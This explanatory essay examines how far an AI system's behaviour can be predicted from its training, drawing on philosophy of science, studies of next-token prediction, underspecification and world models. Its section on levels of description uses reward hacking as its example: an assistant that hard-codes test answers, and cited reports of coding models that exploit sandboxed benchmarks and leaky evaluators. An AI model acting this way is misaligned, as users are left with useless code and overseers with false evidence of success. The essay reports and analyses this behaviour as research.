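# Predicting an AI system's behaviour from how it was trained: levels of description and the limits of reduction

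## The steps from training to behaviour and the levels at which they are described

To build a modern AI system, programmers choose a body of data, a numerical target and a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system does well on the target. They do not write out its behaviour rule by rule. Nobody can tell how the system will act by looking at the finished weights, so people tend to argue from the training, which they do understand. One familiar argument is that a system which learned to predict text can only recombine text. Another is that a system which earned rewards for pleasing human raters will tell people what they want to hear.

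Arguments of this kind are common in debates about AI safety and regulation, and some have led to good predictions. But they all involve several steps between training and behaviour, and each step needs its own assumption about what the system carries over from training to new situations.

### From a body of text to a working assistant

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most companies with leading models don't disclose how they made them, so the easiest model to trace through its development is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the finished models along with the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss family of models, Apertus, that was released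 in the same way.

The first and longest phase is pretraining. The developers gather a corpus, split it into tokens and feed the network one passage after another. At each position the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the loss measures how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This loss is the training objective in this phase, the number that training reduces. Gradient descent calculates for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, much of it from crawled documents and academic papers. Another 100 billion tokens followed, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in this second set, so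 even before later training it is slightly inaccurate to treat the model as purely a product of the web.

When training ends, the weights stop changing. To produce output, the program turns the input tokens into lists of numbers, then uses the weights to transform them layer by layer into probabilities for the next token. The intermediate numbers differ with every input and make up the model's internal computation. Neither the corpus nor the loss determines the form of that computation. Gradient descent finds some arrangement that predicts well, and there may be a great many others.

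A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. Supervised fine-tuning makes an answer more likely by training the model further to reproduce example responses. The smaller of the two Olmo 3 reasoning models, with 7 billion weights, was trained on about 2.27 million such examples, a third of them from one collection of mathematics problems. Other AI models had written most of the responses. Ettinger and colleagues removed examples that mentioned other developers, repeated themselves too much or reflected Chinese political values in their reasoning. Each filter relies on a prediction about generalisation, meaning what a model does on inputs that were not in its training data. The prediction is that a model which learned to copy such passages would produce more of them elsewhere.

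Olmo 3 then went through preference tuning, in which the model learns to make the better of two responses more likely relative to the worse one. Further fine-tuning on responses from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made Olmo 3 worse. But when Ettinger and colleagues paired similar responses with poor ones from a much smaller model and trained on the contrast, Olmo 3 improved. Whether similar text helped or hurt depended on the training objective, which makes it hard to predict the effect of training from the data alone.

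In reinforcement learning, the last phase, the model is trained on responses it generates itself. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) accounts separately for the energy used by the generator, which produces the responses, and the trainer, which updates the weights on them. For each prompt, Olmo 3 produced a group of responses, a checker or another language model scored them, and the update made the higher-scoring ones more probable. Groups in which every response earned the same score provided no training signal, so the developers dropped them. The roughly 100,000 prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. The gains were uneven. In the 7-billion-weight reasoning model, this stage raised the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 75.9 to 88.2. The contest mathematics score fell three points on one year's paper and rose two on the next, although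 the reward also covered mathematics.

These steps produce a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability in each situation. One pretrained model can lead to several policies. Olmo 3, for example, has one line of post-training for explicit reasoning, another for conversation and a third that applies reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning beforehand. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses saved versions from all three to follow, stage by stage, how post-training changes the way a model uses what it represents internally.

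Users never interact with the policy on its own either. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) separates the trained model from the product around it. The product adds standing instructions, stored documents, safety filters, tools and a decoding rule that picks one token from the model's probabilities. Some products also treat certain outputs as commands, run them and feed the results back into the next prompt. This loop can manage a software project, even though each call to the model is still next-token prediction. Lin also warns against confusing the distribution a model has learned with the samples a particular decoding rule draws from it. The even, cautious voice of a chat assistant comes partly from low-randomness decoding and long standing instructions, and the same weights can sound quite different without them.

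Gradient descent turns a corpus and an objective into weights. The weights shape the model's internal computation, which produces its output, and the output shapes the conduct of the whole system. The early steps only partly determine the later ones. This is generally called underspecification, which means that many different models fit the training data and objective equally well.

### One behaviour at five levels

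Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a function that converts dates between two calendars, and the project comes with twelve tests. The assistant writes a function that recognises the twelve dates in the tests and returns the expected answers. The function passes every test but is useless for any other date. Programmers call this hard-coding. It is a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found similar behaviour in frontier coding models, which tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it on hard problems.

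We can make several true claims about the assistant in this story, and they are about different kinds of things. A claim's level of description is the kind of thing it is about.

| Level | The hard-coding, described at that level | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | Reinforcement learning made passing programs more probable, and the reward gave hard-coded and general solutions the same score. | The reward code and the training logs |
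| Data | The training text included programs that special-case known inputs, or documents about how the test environment works. | A search of the corpus; retraining without those documents |
| Internal mechanism | Part of the computation picks out the expected values in the test file and copies them into the answer. | Changes to the internal computation while the model writes the function |
| Behaviour | The assistant passes visible tests far more often than tests it has not seen. | Pass rates on both sets of tests |
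| Character or agent | The assistant aims to pass the tests and knows that the user wanted something else. | Its conduct across many tasks, including whether it discloses the trick |

All five rows can hold at once, but none of them guarantees another. In the step from the training process to behaviour, for example, a reward that cannot distinguish hard-coding from a real solution will strengthen hard-coding only if the model sometimes tries it during training. Users will be affected only if the hard-coding carries over to tasks outside the training set. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports an experiment on this step. The researchers trained four open models on 1,461 hard programming problems and rewarded them through a leaky evaluator, one that a program could fool. They used a strict evaluator only for auditing and held out another 163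 problems from training. They also varied how a model could learn about the testing environment. In one arm the prompt described it, and in the other the model had seen it described earlier in synthetic documents. The second arm changes the data but not the reward.

At the level of behaviour, *SpecBench* (2026) measures a "reward hacking gap" in coding agents. The agents build a piece of software against visible tests of single features, and held-out tests then exercise the features in combination, as a real user would. The gap is the difference between the two pass rates. At the 90th percentile, towards the bad end of the range, the gap widens by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The measurement is useful, but a gap alone does not establish cheating, because an agent that did its best on each feature and failed to make them work together would also show one.

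The choice between levels matters because descriptions that fit a model's current behaviour equally well can lead to different predictions about its future behaviour. Perhaps the date-converting assistant hard-codes only when it fails to find a general method, in which case a more capable successor should do it less. Or perhaps something in the model favours passing the tests by whatever route is easiest, in which case greater capability may just bring subtler tricks. *Coding or Cheating?* reports that some models could recognise that they were inside a sandboxed benchmark and went on exploiting it. This suggests the second explanation, but does not show that the same disposition governs what those models do for paying customers.

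### Two older schemes: Marr's levels and the biologists' distinction

Researchers in other sciences faced this difficulty long before AI researchers did. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any information-processing system can be analysed at three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, and the implementation level describes how these are physically realised. In Marr's example of a cash register, arithmetic explains why the order of the items does not affect the total, whatever method of addition the machine uses and whatever its parts are made of.

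Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to AI. They put the training objective at the computational level, the representations and procedures that experimenters infer from a model's errors at the algorithmic level, and artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level. They argue for starting at the computational level because people wrote the objective and so understand it better than anything else about the system. Knowing the objective can help predict behaviour. A network that learned to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string, even if the task has nothing to do with how common the string is. GPT-4, asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29.

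Marr's levels fit an assistant less closely than a cash register, which was built to do one job. An assistant has been through text prediction, imitation, preference tuning and reward in turn, and the problem its designers had in mind (write a correct function) may differ from the problem its training posed (pass these tests). Marr's top level therefore splits in two for a trained system. The objective belongs to the training process, while the problem the finished model solves has to be found by studying its behaviour. His two lower levels both fall under internal mechanism. The training data and the model's character have no obvious place in his scheme.

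The exchange behind *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) was about whether language models shed light on human language processing. Several commentators argued that a model's match with human behaviour at Marr's computational level does not justify conclusions about the algorithm or the hardware. Similarly, knowing a model's training objective is not enough to determine which of many solutions gradient descent found.

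Biologists distinguish why a trait evolved from how it works now, which Ernst Mayr called its ultimate and proximate causes. A taste for sweetness evolved because sweet foods supplied energy, but it works through receptors on the tongue that respond just as well to a sweetener with no calories. Someone who knew only the evolutionary story would wrongly predict that people have no use for diet drinks. In AI, the objective and the data correspond to natural selection, and the computation that the weights carry out corresponds to the receptors. A reward for passing tests explains why a model tends to hard-code, but what triggers that tendency and what would stop it depend on the mechanism.

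The parallel between training and evolution is imperfect in one important way. Evolution shapes genes, which build a brain that then learns over a lifetime, whereas gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce the behaviour. Training therefore resembles an animal's upbringing as much as its ancestry. With a model like Olmo 3, researchers can also inspect the system at successive points in training, a kind of evidence that people who study evolution seldom have.

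### Two claims that share the name of reductionism

The statement that a model is nothing but numbers and arithmetic combines two different claims. The first is that the weights, the code and the input completely determine the behaviour. The second is that lower-level facts are enough to predict the behaviour, or give the best explanation of it.

For AI systems, the first claim is about as secure as such claims get. Running the same weights with the same code on the same input, and with the same random numbers for the decoding rule, produces the same output, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. For an agent, the input includes everything its tools send back. The claim also holds for training, since the data, their order, the code and the random seeds together fix the weights. In principle, a person with the complete record of Olmo 3's training could derive every answer it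 will ever give. But the only known way to do this is to repeat the training, which for the larger model took about 47 days of pretraining on up to 1,024 graphics processors, and then run the result. This only makes a copy of the model to observe, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know the behaviour beforehand.

Philosophers of biology make the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) describes ontological reduction as the idea that an organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions, and epistemic reduction as the idea that knowledge about organisms reduces to knowledge about molecules. Almost everyone in the field accepts some version of ontological reduction, but epistemic reduction is still disputed and does not follow directly from it.

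The philosopher Ernest Nagel worked out what the second claim would require. One theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other's. When the higher theory uses terms the lower one lacks, as biology uses the term "reproduction" and biochemistry does not, the derivation needs extra statements that contain terms from both, called bridge principles. The vocabulary of losses, gradients and rewards likewise has no word for honesty, flattery or cheating. In the context of AI, a bridge principle is the assumption that allows a step from a claim at one level to a claim at another. Anyone who reasons from a reward to a flattering assistant has used one, whether or not they wrote it down. One-way conditionals can be enough for Nagel's purposes, and they are enough for forecasting, which requires inferring behaviour from training but not training from behaviour.

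The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* lists three things that Nagel thought a bridge principle might be: a connection of meaning, a convention, or a factual hypothesis. Suppose someone defines a model's goal as whatever its reward measured. A model rewarded for passing tests then has passing tests as its goal, but this is true by convention and predicts nothing about the next task. To make a prediction, the speaker has to claim something factual that could be false, for instance that the model will go on favouring test-passing code where no tests exist. Nagel also asked that bridge principles be well established and not picked to suit the conclusion, and many arguments about AI would fail for this reason alone.

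Two classic papers argue that the second kind of reductionism often fails where the first holds. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that a scientist could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. His best example is superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain it for 30 years before anyone did. Anderson thought that breaking a known phenomenon down into its parts can be fruitful, but that working out an unknown one from its parts is all but impossible. A similar imbalance is plausible for AI. Tracing a hard-coding habit back to a flaw in the reward, once someone has noticed the habit, is much easier than predicting it from the reward.

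In *Special Sciences*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1974) discussed Gresham's law, an economic generalisation about what happens in monetary exchanges under certain conditions. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some consist of handing over strings of wampum, others of handing over dollar bills, and others of signing a cheque. Fodor saw no prospect of a physical category that covers all of them and appears in a physical law. He wrote that a perfect match between the economic and physical vocabularies would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". Hard-coding looks similar. One program lists the expected answers, another reads them from a file, and a third alters the comparison so that any answer counts as correct. These programs share little text, and two models with different weights may produce them through different internal routes. A generalisation such as "models hard-code more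 when the task is beyond them" could hold across all of these cases without any matching generalisation about weights.

Fodor's argument has limits. He acknowledged that whether the categories line up is an empirical question, and within a single model they might. Researchers who study mechanisms look for such alignments, and causal abstraction is one formal account of when a high-level description matches the underlying computation. The philosopher Elliott Sober goes further in his criticism. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, he separates the thesis that physics can explain each single occurrence from the thesis that it can explain each higher-level law, and disputes the common belief that examples like Fodor's refute them. The first thesis is easier to apply to AI. An engineer may be able to explain fully, from the activations up, why one model hard-coded a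 function in one case, and still be unable to predict what the next model will do. Forecasting requires a generalisation, and which level will supply it is an open question in each case.

### What a checkable prediction has to name

The prediction "It learned to pass tests, so it will cheat" is too vague to check until the speaker specifies the system, the conditions, the level of description and the bridge principle.

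A forecast must specify the system in more detail than the model's name. Lin advises anyone who describes what a model can do to specify the surrounding software, the tools and the decoding rule, and a forecast should include these along with the stage of training. It must also state the conditions, which are the situations in which the behaviour should appear, such as programming tasks whose visible tests cover only part of the specification and which the model rarely solves unaided. The level of description determines what would count as success. Pass rates can confirm or refute a forecast about behaviour, while a forecast about the model's aims needs evidence from many more kinds of situation. A forecast also needs a bridge principle, which most arguments leave out.

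A testable version of the loose remark might name a model and predict that, after reinforcement learning with a test-based reward, the gap between its visible and held-out pass rates will be wider than before that stage. The prediction would cover partly tested tasks from outside the training set, with the model given access to the project's files. The bridge principle is that rewarding hard-coded and real solutions alike makes hard-coding more probable on new tasks as well as old ones. If the gap does not widen, the model may never have tried hard-coding during training, or it may have done so without the habit carrying over to new tasks. Researchers could tell which happened from the training logs.

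## What can be inferred from training on next-token prediction

A popular argument about language models goes straight from the pretraining objective to a verdict on what they can do. Developers trained the model to predict the next word, so it only predicts words, and therefore it cannot understand or plan. Lin finds versions of this in journalism, in institutional guidance and in scientific publishing. The statement about pretraining is true, but the verdict depends on bridge principles that hardly anyone states. Written out in full, the argument runs:

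1. Developers adjusted the weights to lower the model's next-token loss.
2. Each time the model runs, it outputs probabilities for the next token.
3. A system does only what its training objective measured.
4. Nothing that only predicts tokens can understand or plan.
5. So the model cannot understand or plan.

Statements 3 and 4 are the bridge principles, and both depend heavily on the word "only". "It only predicts tokens" is true as a description of the output, but it does not rule out planning. A person playing chess by post sends only moves written on cards, yet can still have a plan. If the statement is meant to describe the computation behind the output, it is a factual hypothesis about the mechanism, and the objective does not support it. Gradient descent favours whatever computation lowers the loss. If working out the end of a sentence before writing its beginning lowers the loss,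 training may well produce a model that does so.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this mistake the redescription fallacy: arguing that a system must lack some capacity because its operations can be described in plainer terms, such as statistical calculation or linear algebra. By that reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is just hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is just neurons firing. But Millière and Buckner accept such arguments when the critic adds evidence that systems fitting the plainer description inherently lack the capacity.

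Evidence like that exists for some tasks. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) considers documents that give a large number and then list its prime factors. A program can generate such documents with little computation by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A language model has to write the product before the factors, so it can complete the document only by factoring, which computer scientists often assume to be intractable for the product of two large random primes. On that assumption, Cao and Vempala prove that a language model must fail once the numbers pass a certain size. Their proof covers one task and rests on an explicit assumption about its difficulty. It doesn't show a limit specific to prediction, since a person or any other efficient procedure would also fail to factor the product. There is no comparable proof for the popular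 argument about understanding and planning.

Researchers have already tested an older argument of this type. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack the structure needed to recombine familiar elements systematically, as people do when they understand a new sentence made of old words. The SCAN dataset tests this ability with commands such as "jump twice", which a network has to turn into the sequence JUMP JUMP. Its test commands include longer sequences and combinations that were absent from training. Early networks did badly. Many transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have since reached good to perfect accuracy on SCAN and similar tests. Some needed changes to the architecture or extra data, but one standard transformer generalised systematically after training on a stream of related tasks. Millière and Buckner conclude that facts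 about untrained networks seldom settle what trained ones can do. They add that success on these tests does not completely settle the question either, because a network could pass by implementing symbolic rules or in some quite different way.

### Arguments that understanding is unnecessary, or impossible

A more careful sceptic might say that the training makes talk of understanding unnecessary. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls this a superfluity argument and distinguishes it from an exclusion argument, which claims that a model's history rules out understanding.

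A superfluity argument works only if the explanation from training competes with the explanation in mental terms, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and is also the better explanation. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues think both conditions are harder to meet than people realise. Completing the prompt "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a next-token problem and a logic problem, so a model could have learned to reason while learning to predict. The explanation from training is simpler, but it would fit equally well if the model had answered "purple", whereas the hypothesis that a model has a certain ability at least predicts success on other tests of that ability.

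The best-known exclusion argument comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues that was mostly about the scale, sources and social harms of language models. The paper argues that a language model's text cannot be based on communicative intent, or on any model of the reader's state of mind, because the model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This assumes that the model did not learn to represent readers anyway, perhaps during post-training, when the reward often comes from an estimate of what people prefer. It also assumes that understanding requires a history of real communication. Cognitive scientists disagree about what understanding requires, so the argument can only persuade people who already accept this second assumption.

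Post-training also makes the argument's starting point out of date for any assistant. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) argues that an assistant is like Play-Doh, because developers keep changing its weights to make it better at answering questions. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it, and the manufacturer started to sell it as a toy and added colours and moulds. WD-40 was developed to displace water, and many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little sign that the company ever reworked the basic product for that purpose. The paper concludes that Play-Doh became a toy while WD-40 is still a water displacer. This is a reasonable way to decide what to call an assistant, but we can't predict how it will behave from a name for its function.

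Another of their examples, which is more useful for prediction, imagines one model that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. Both models predict tokens, so next-token prediction cannot explain why the baseball model can answer questions about pitchers of the 1970s but does very badly on whisking eggs. The difference in their data explains it. Since the data are also part of training, the example shows that the objective alone is not enough to predict behaviour, but it is not evidence against predicting behaviour from training in general. Lin makes a similar point about the software around the model. GeneGPT, which connected OpenAI's Codex model to a public genetics database, scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark on which language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

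In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the sceptics confuse levels of optimisation. Selecting for good prediction may produce a system whose own steps look nothing like prediction, much as evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they do sums without thinking about it. He cites a study of how the model Claude works out where a line of text will break, which found geometric operations on a count of characters. He also argues that human brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input, so anyone who calls a model a mere predictor should say the same of people. His argument about levels does not depend on this comparison, which relies on predictive coding, a theory of the brain that is still under debate.

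Alexander goes further when he says that the inside of a model, described abstractly, probably looks like a world-model. Like the sceptic, he is inferring the mechanism from the objective, and he needs a bridge principle to do it. His would be that nothing can predict text this well without representing what the text is about.

### What sceptics can still maintain

These replies show that the argument from the objective does not prove that models lack understanding. They leave open whether models understand, and sceptics can still hold several more modest positions.

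People who describe their feelings have written much of the text that models learn from, so a model would produce similar descriptions whether or not it had feelings. A model's statement that it is in pain is therefore weak evidence of pain. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues acknowledge that in this case the explanation from training plausibly competes with the explanation that the model is conscious. They think belief and desire are easier to attribute, at least on accounts that require only an internal state with the right content and effects.

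Sceptics can also point out that the pretraining loss measures whether a continuation matches what a writer put next, not whether it is true. Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that training preserves the patterns of evidence-based writing but loses the links between particular claims and the evidence for them. A model can therefore produce a citation that has no connection to the study it names. This is a reason to check how a given product handles sources, but it does not show that models are always unreliable, because post-training can favour accuracy and a search tool can restore the link.

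A third sceptical argument is based on behaviour. If a model has a general ability, it should do well on every task for which that ability is enough, so failure on simple variants is evidence that it was doing something narrower. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and a surgeon refuses to operate, saying "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, models still gave this answer when users changed the riddle so that the mother had died. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that such failures are some evidence, but warn against reading too much into them. People, too, often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may do so because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which is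 closer to a problem of perception than of reasoning.

### Predictions that did follow from the objective

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues also complain that explanations from training account for everything in retrospect and predict nothing. That is a fair criticism of the slogan, but in *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the objective, as Ku and colleagues later recommended, and did derive predictions from it. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.) They expected models to do better on tasks that are common in Internet text than on rare tasks of equal complexity. They also expected models to do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks with only one right answer. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less.

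Their argument about answers uses Bayes' rule. Finding the output that maximises P(output | input) is equivalent to maximising

P(input | output) × P(output),

where P(output) is how probable the output is as a piece of text, whatever the question was. In a simple cipher, each coded message has exactly one solution. P(input | output) is then zero for every wrong answer, and P(output) should make no difference. But a real network is unlikely to have estimated P(input | output) perfectly, so some near misses keep a little probability. Among those candidates, P(output) pulls the model towards the more ordinary sentence. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the network actually performs this calculation, only that a system which solves the prediction problem imperfectly should behave as though it did. This is an explicit bridge principle, and it could have turned out to be false.

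"Embers of Autoregression" tested its predictions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks. For tasks involving sentences, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones, and then shuffled the result to get very improbable word sequences. One of the ciphers tested, rot-13, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and people use it online to hide spoilers.

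| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Accuracy, probable or common case | Accuracy, improbable or rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a sequence of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding into rot-13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

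The errors were also of the expected kind. Given the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" in a rarer cipher with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It correctly applied (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, to 328, but got (7/5)x + 31 wrong for the same number. Difficulty identifying individual letters does not explain the cipher results, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both spelled almost all of 1,000 test words correctly. The prediction that input probability would affect performance had less support, since GPT-3.5 showed no significant effect when encoding into rot-13.

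McCoy and colleagues argued that some cases are harder than others for these models, and explicitly denied arguing that the models are incapable of the hard ones. The training objective gave them good grounds for inferring relative difficulty but none for inferring incapacity. Their claim can also stay true as models improve, whereas a single success would refute a claim of incapacity.

This reasoning also requires a clear idea of what an ideal predictor would do. Ku and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4 estimated the probabilities of related events. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to 1, but GPT-4's estimates systematically broke this and similar rules, in much the same pattern as human estimates. These errors in probability may not count as failures under the pretraining objective, since a perfect predictor of human writing would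 reproduce human mistakes.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the GPT-4 tests on a newer model, a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Its accuracy on the cipher was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable, far better than GPT-4 in both cases but still sensitive to probability. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared on the original tests: o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. The difference returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, by asking o1 to sort lists in which every word began with the letter "i". Even on the acronyms, o1 used far more reasoning tokens for the rare version. McCoy and colleagues concluded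 that a complete account of a model must consider every kind of optimisation it has been through, since optimising for reasoning had improved the results without removing the influence of pretraining.

Evidence about later models is less direct. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o reasoned correctly while decoding two nonsense words, but its final answer contained the real word "ranker" instead of "rakibo". *CDH-Bench* (2026) tested eight models that take images as input, and seven were less accurate on pictures that contradict common sense than on matched pictures that agree with it. Among the stronger models, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop, but it was also the weakest of the frontier models on the ordinary pictures. The 2023 argument would predict a bias towards the expected answer. But these models learned from images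 as well as text, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of next-token training.

*Thinking Out of Order* (2026) compares ordinary language models, which write from left to right, with masked diffusion models, which start from a blanked-out text and fill in tokens in any order. Ordinary models become considerably less accurate when the prompt tells them to give the answer before the reasoning, while masked diffusion models stay about as accurate either way. Masked diffusion models tend to fill in high-confidence tokens first, which are usually in the reasoning, and leave the answer until later even when it comes first on the page. The paper identifies cases in which this effect weakens, but the drop in accuracy follows from how a model produces text and mostly goes away when the method changes.

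### Why a low loss leaves behaviour open

McCoy and colleagues predicted averages over many examples. Predicting what a model will do in a particular kind of situation is harder because of how the loss is defined.

The loss in pretraining is called cross-entropy. At each position in a text, take the probability q that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and calculate −ln q. The loss is the average over all n positions:

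L = −(1/n) × Σ ln q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.9, the loss on that token is 0.105 nats. If it gave the token a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.303 nats.

Suppose that two models make the same predictions except in one context, which comes up once in every million tokens. There, one model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Their losses differ by (ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) / 1,000,000, or about 2.2 millionths of a nat per token, which is too little to notice on a training curve. But the models behave very differently in that context, which might be a request that is rare on the public web but that one company's customers make all day. If it came up at every tenth token in that company's product, the difference there would be 0.22 nats per token, 100,000 times as large as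 in training.

A low loss does still limit how common large errors can be in text like the training data. Cross-entropy is the sum of the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can get below, and an excess due to the model's errors. The excess is an average over contexts, and no context can contribute less than zero. If the excess is 0.01 nats per token, then contexts in which the model is off by a nat or more can make up at most 1% of the text. Nobody knows exactly how unpredictable human writing is, so the excess for a real model is unknown. Even a known excess would put very little limit on the model's errors in rare contexts.

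Cao and Vempala prove a much stronger result, with the same limitation, about whether a model with a low next-token loss also gets longer passages right. They consider tests that read the text so far and the next k tokens, then return yes or no, for example according to whether a step in a calculation is valid. A test's advantage is the difference between how often it returns yes for real continuations and for the model's, averaged over all positions. Cao and Vempala show that any test with an advantage of a can be used to improve the model. Reducing the probability of continuations whose test result is more common in the model's output than in real text lowers the loss by at least a²/4k nats per token. So if a slightly larger network cannot reduce the loss by that much, no test of limited size has an advantage greater than a.

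This counts against the view that predicting one token at a time can only produce shallow imitation. If a small network could check a chain of reasoning steps, then a model that minimises next-token loss has to get such chains right, on average and within the window of k tokens. But the theorem is about recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers in current models, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss available at a given size. Its guarantee also doesn't cover the rare context in the example above. In that context the right token always comes next, but the worse model produces it only a tenth of the time, so a test aimed at that context would have an advantage of 0.9 in telling the model's text from real text. Averaged over all positions, the advantage would be only 0.9 millionths. With a window of one token and a tolerance of 1%, the procedure ignores any improvement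 smaller than 25 millionths of a nat, which is more than ten times the difference between the two models.

Models trained on the same data with the same objective can generalize differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same pretraining, data and objective, and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some copies had evidently learned to classify one sentence as following from the other whenever the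 two shared their words, a shortcut that works well on the standard data.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the problem in several other fields. They trained sets of models that differed only in their random seeds and did about equally well on standard tests. Image classifiers from the same set varied far more on pixelated pictures than on ordinary ones. Models for detecting eye disease diverged on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data, and models for skin conditions diverged across skin types. The developers had no reason to prefer one model over another, because the score they used for selection barely differed.

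These systems were small, and each learned a narrow task. The training data of a model trained on a large part of the Internet includes many more examples where a shortcut fails, so the exact numbers probably do not carry over. The experiments still show that models with the same objective, the same data and nearly the same score can behave differently on new inputs. A forecaster would need evidence from a current model, or from several training runs of the same kind, to assume that it will behave like others trained the same way.

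### Whether good prediction requires a world model

One bridge principle is that a system cannot predict well across many situations unless it represents what produces the data. This principle would narrow down the possible models considerably. In Ku and colleagues' version, predicting text accurately requires implicit inferences about the events the words describe. Researchers have tested the idea in small artificial settings where they know exactly what there is to represent.

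In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts listed moves such as "E3" but did not include the board or the rules, and the model learned to propose legal moves almost without error. The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the model's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes were wrong on fewer than 2% of squares. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers edited the internal numbers to flip a disc from one colour to the other. The model's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that a simpler probe works if it classifies discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white, which suggests that the model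 represents the board relative to the player about to move.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Their test was inspired by the history of astronomy, where Kepler described planetary orbits accurately before Newton explained them. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then fine-tuned it on a small amount of data to predict the force acting on a planet. A model that based its predictions on Newton's law of gravitation should have learned this easily. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best fitted them was nonsensical and changed depending on which solar systems were sampled.

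The same researchers applied their method to Othello. When they fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, its errors often left the set of legal moves unchanged. This helps to reconcile the two findings, because the model had represented enough of the board to predict the next legal move, and training had put little pressure on it to represent more. The same may be true of orbits, since continuing an ellipse is enough to predict a planet's next position without any knowledge of forces. The two methods also measure different things. Editing the internal numbers shows what the model uses for its existing task, while fine-tuning on a new task shows what it builds on when it learns another.

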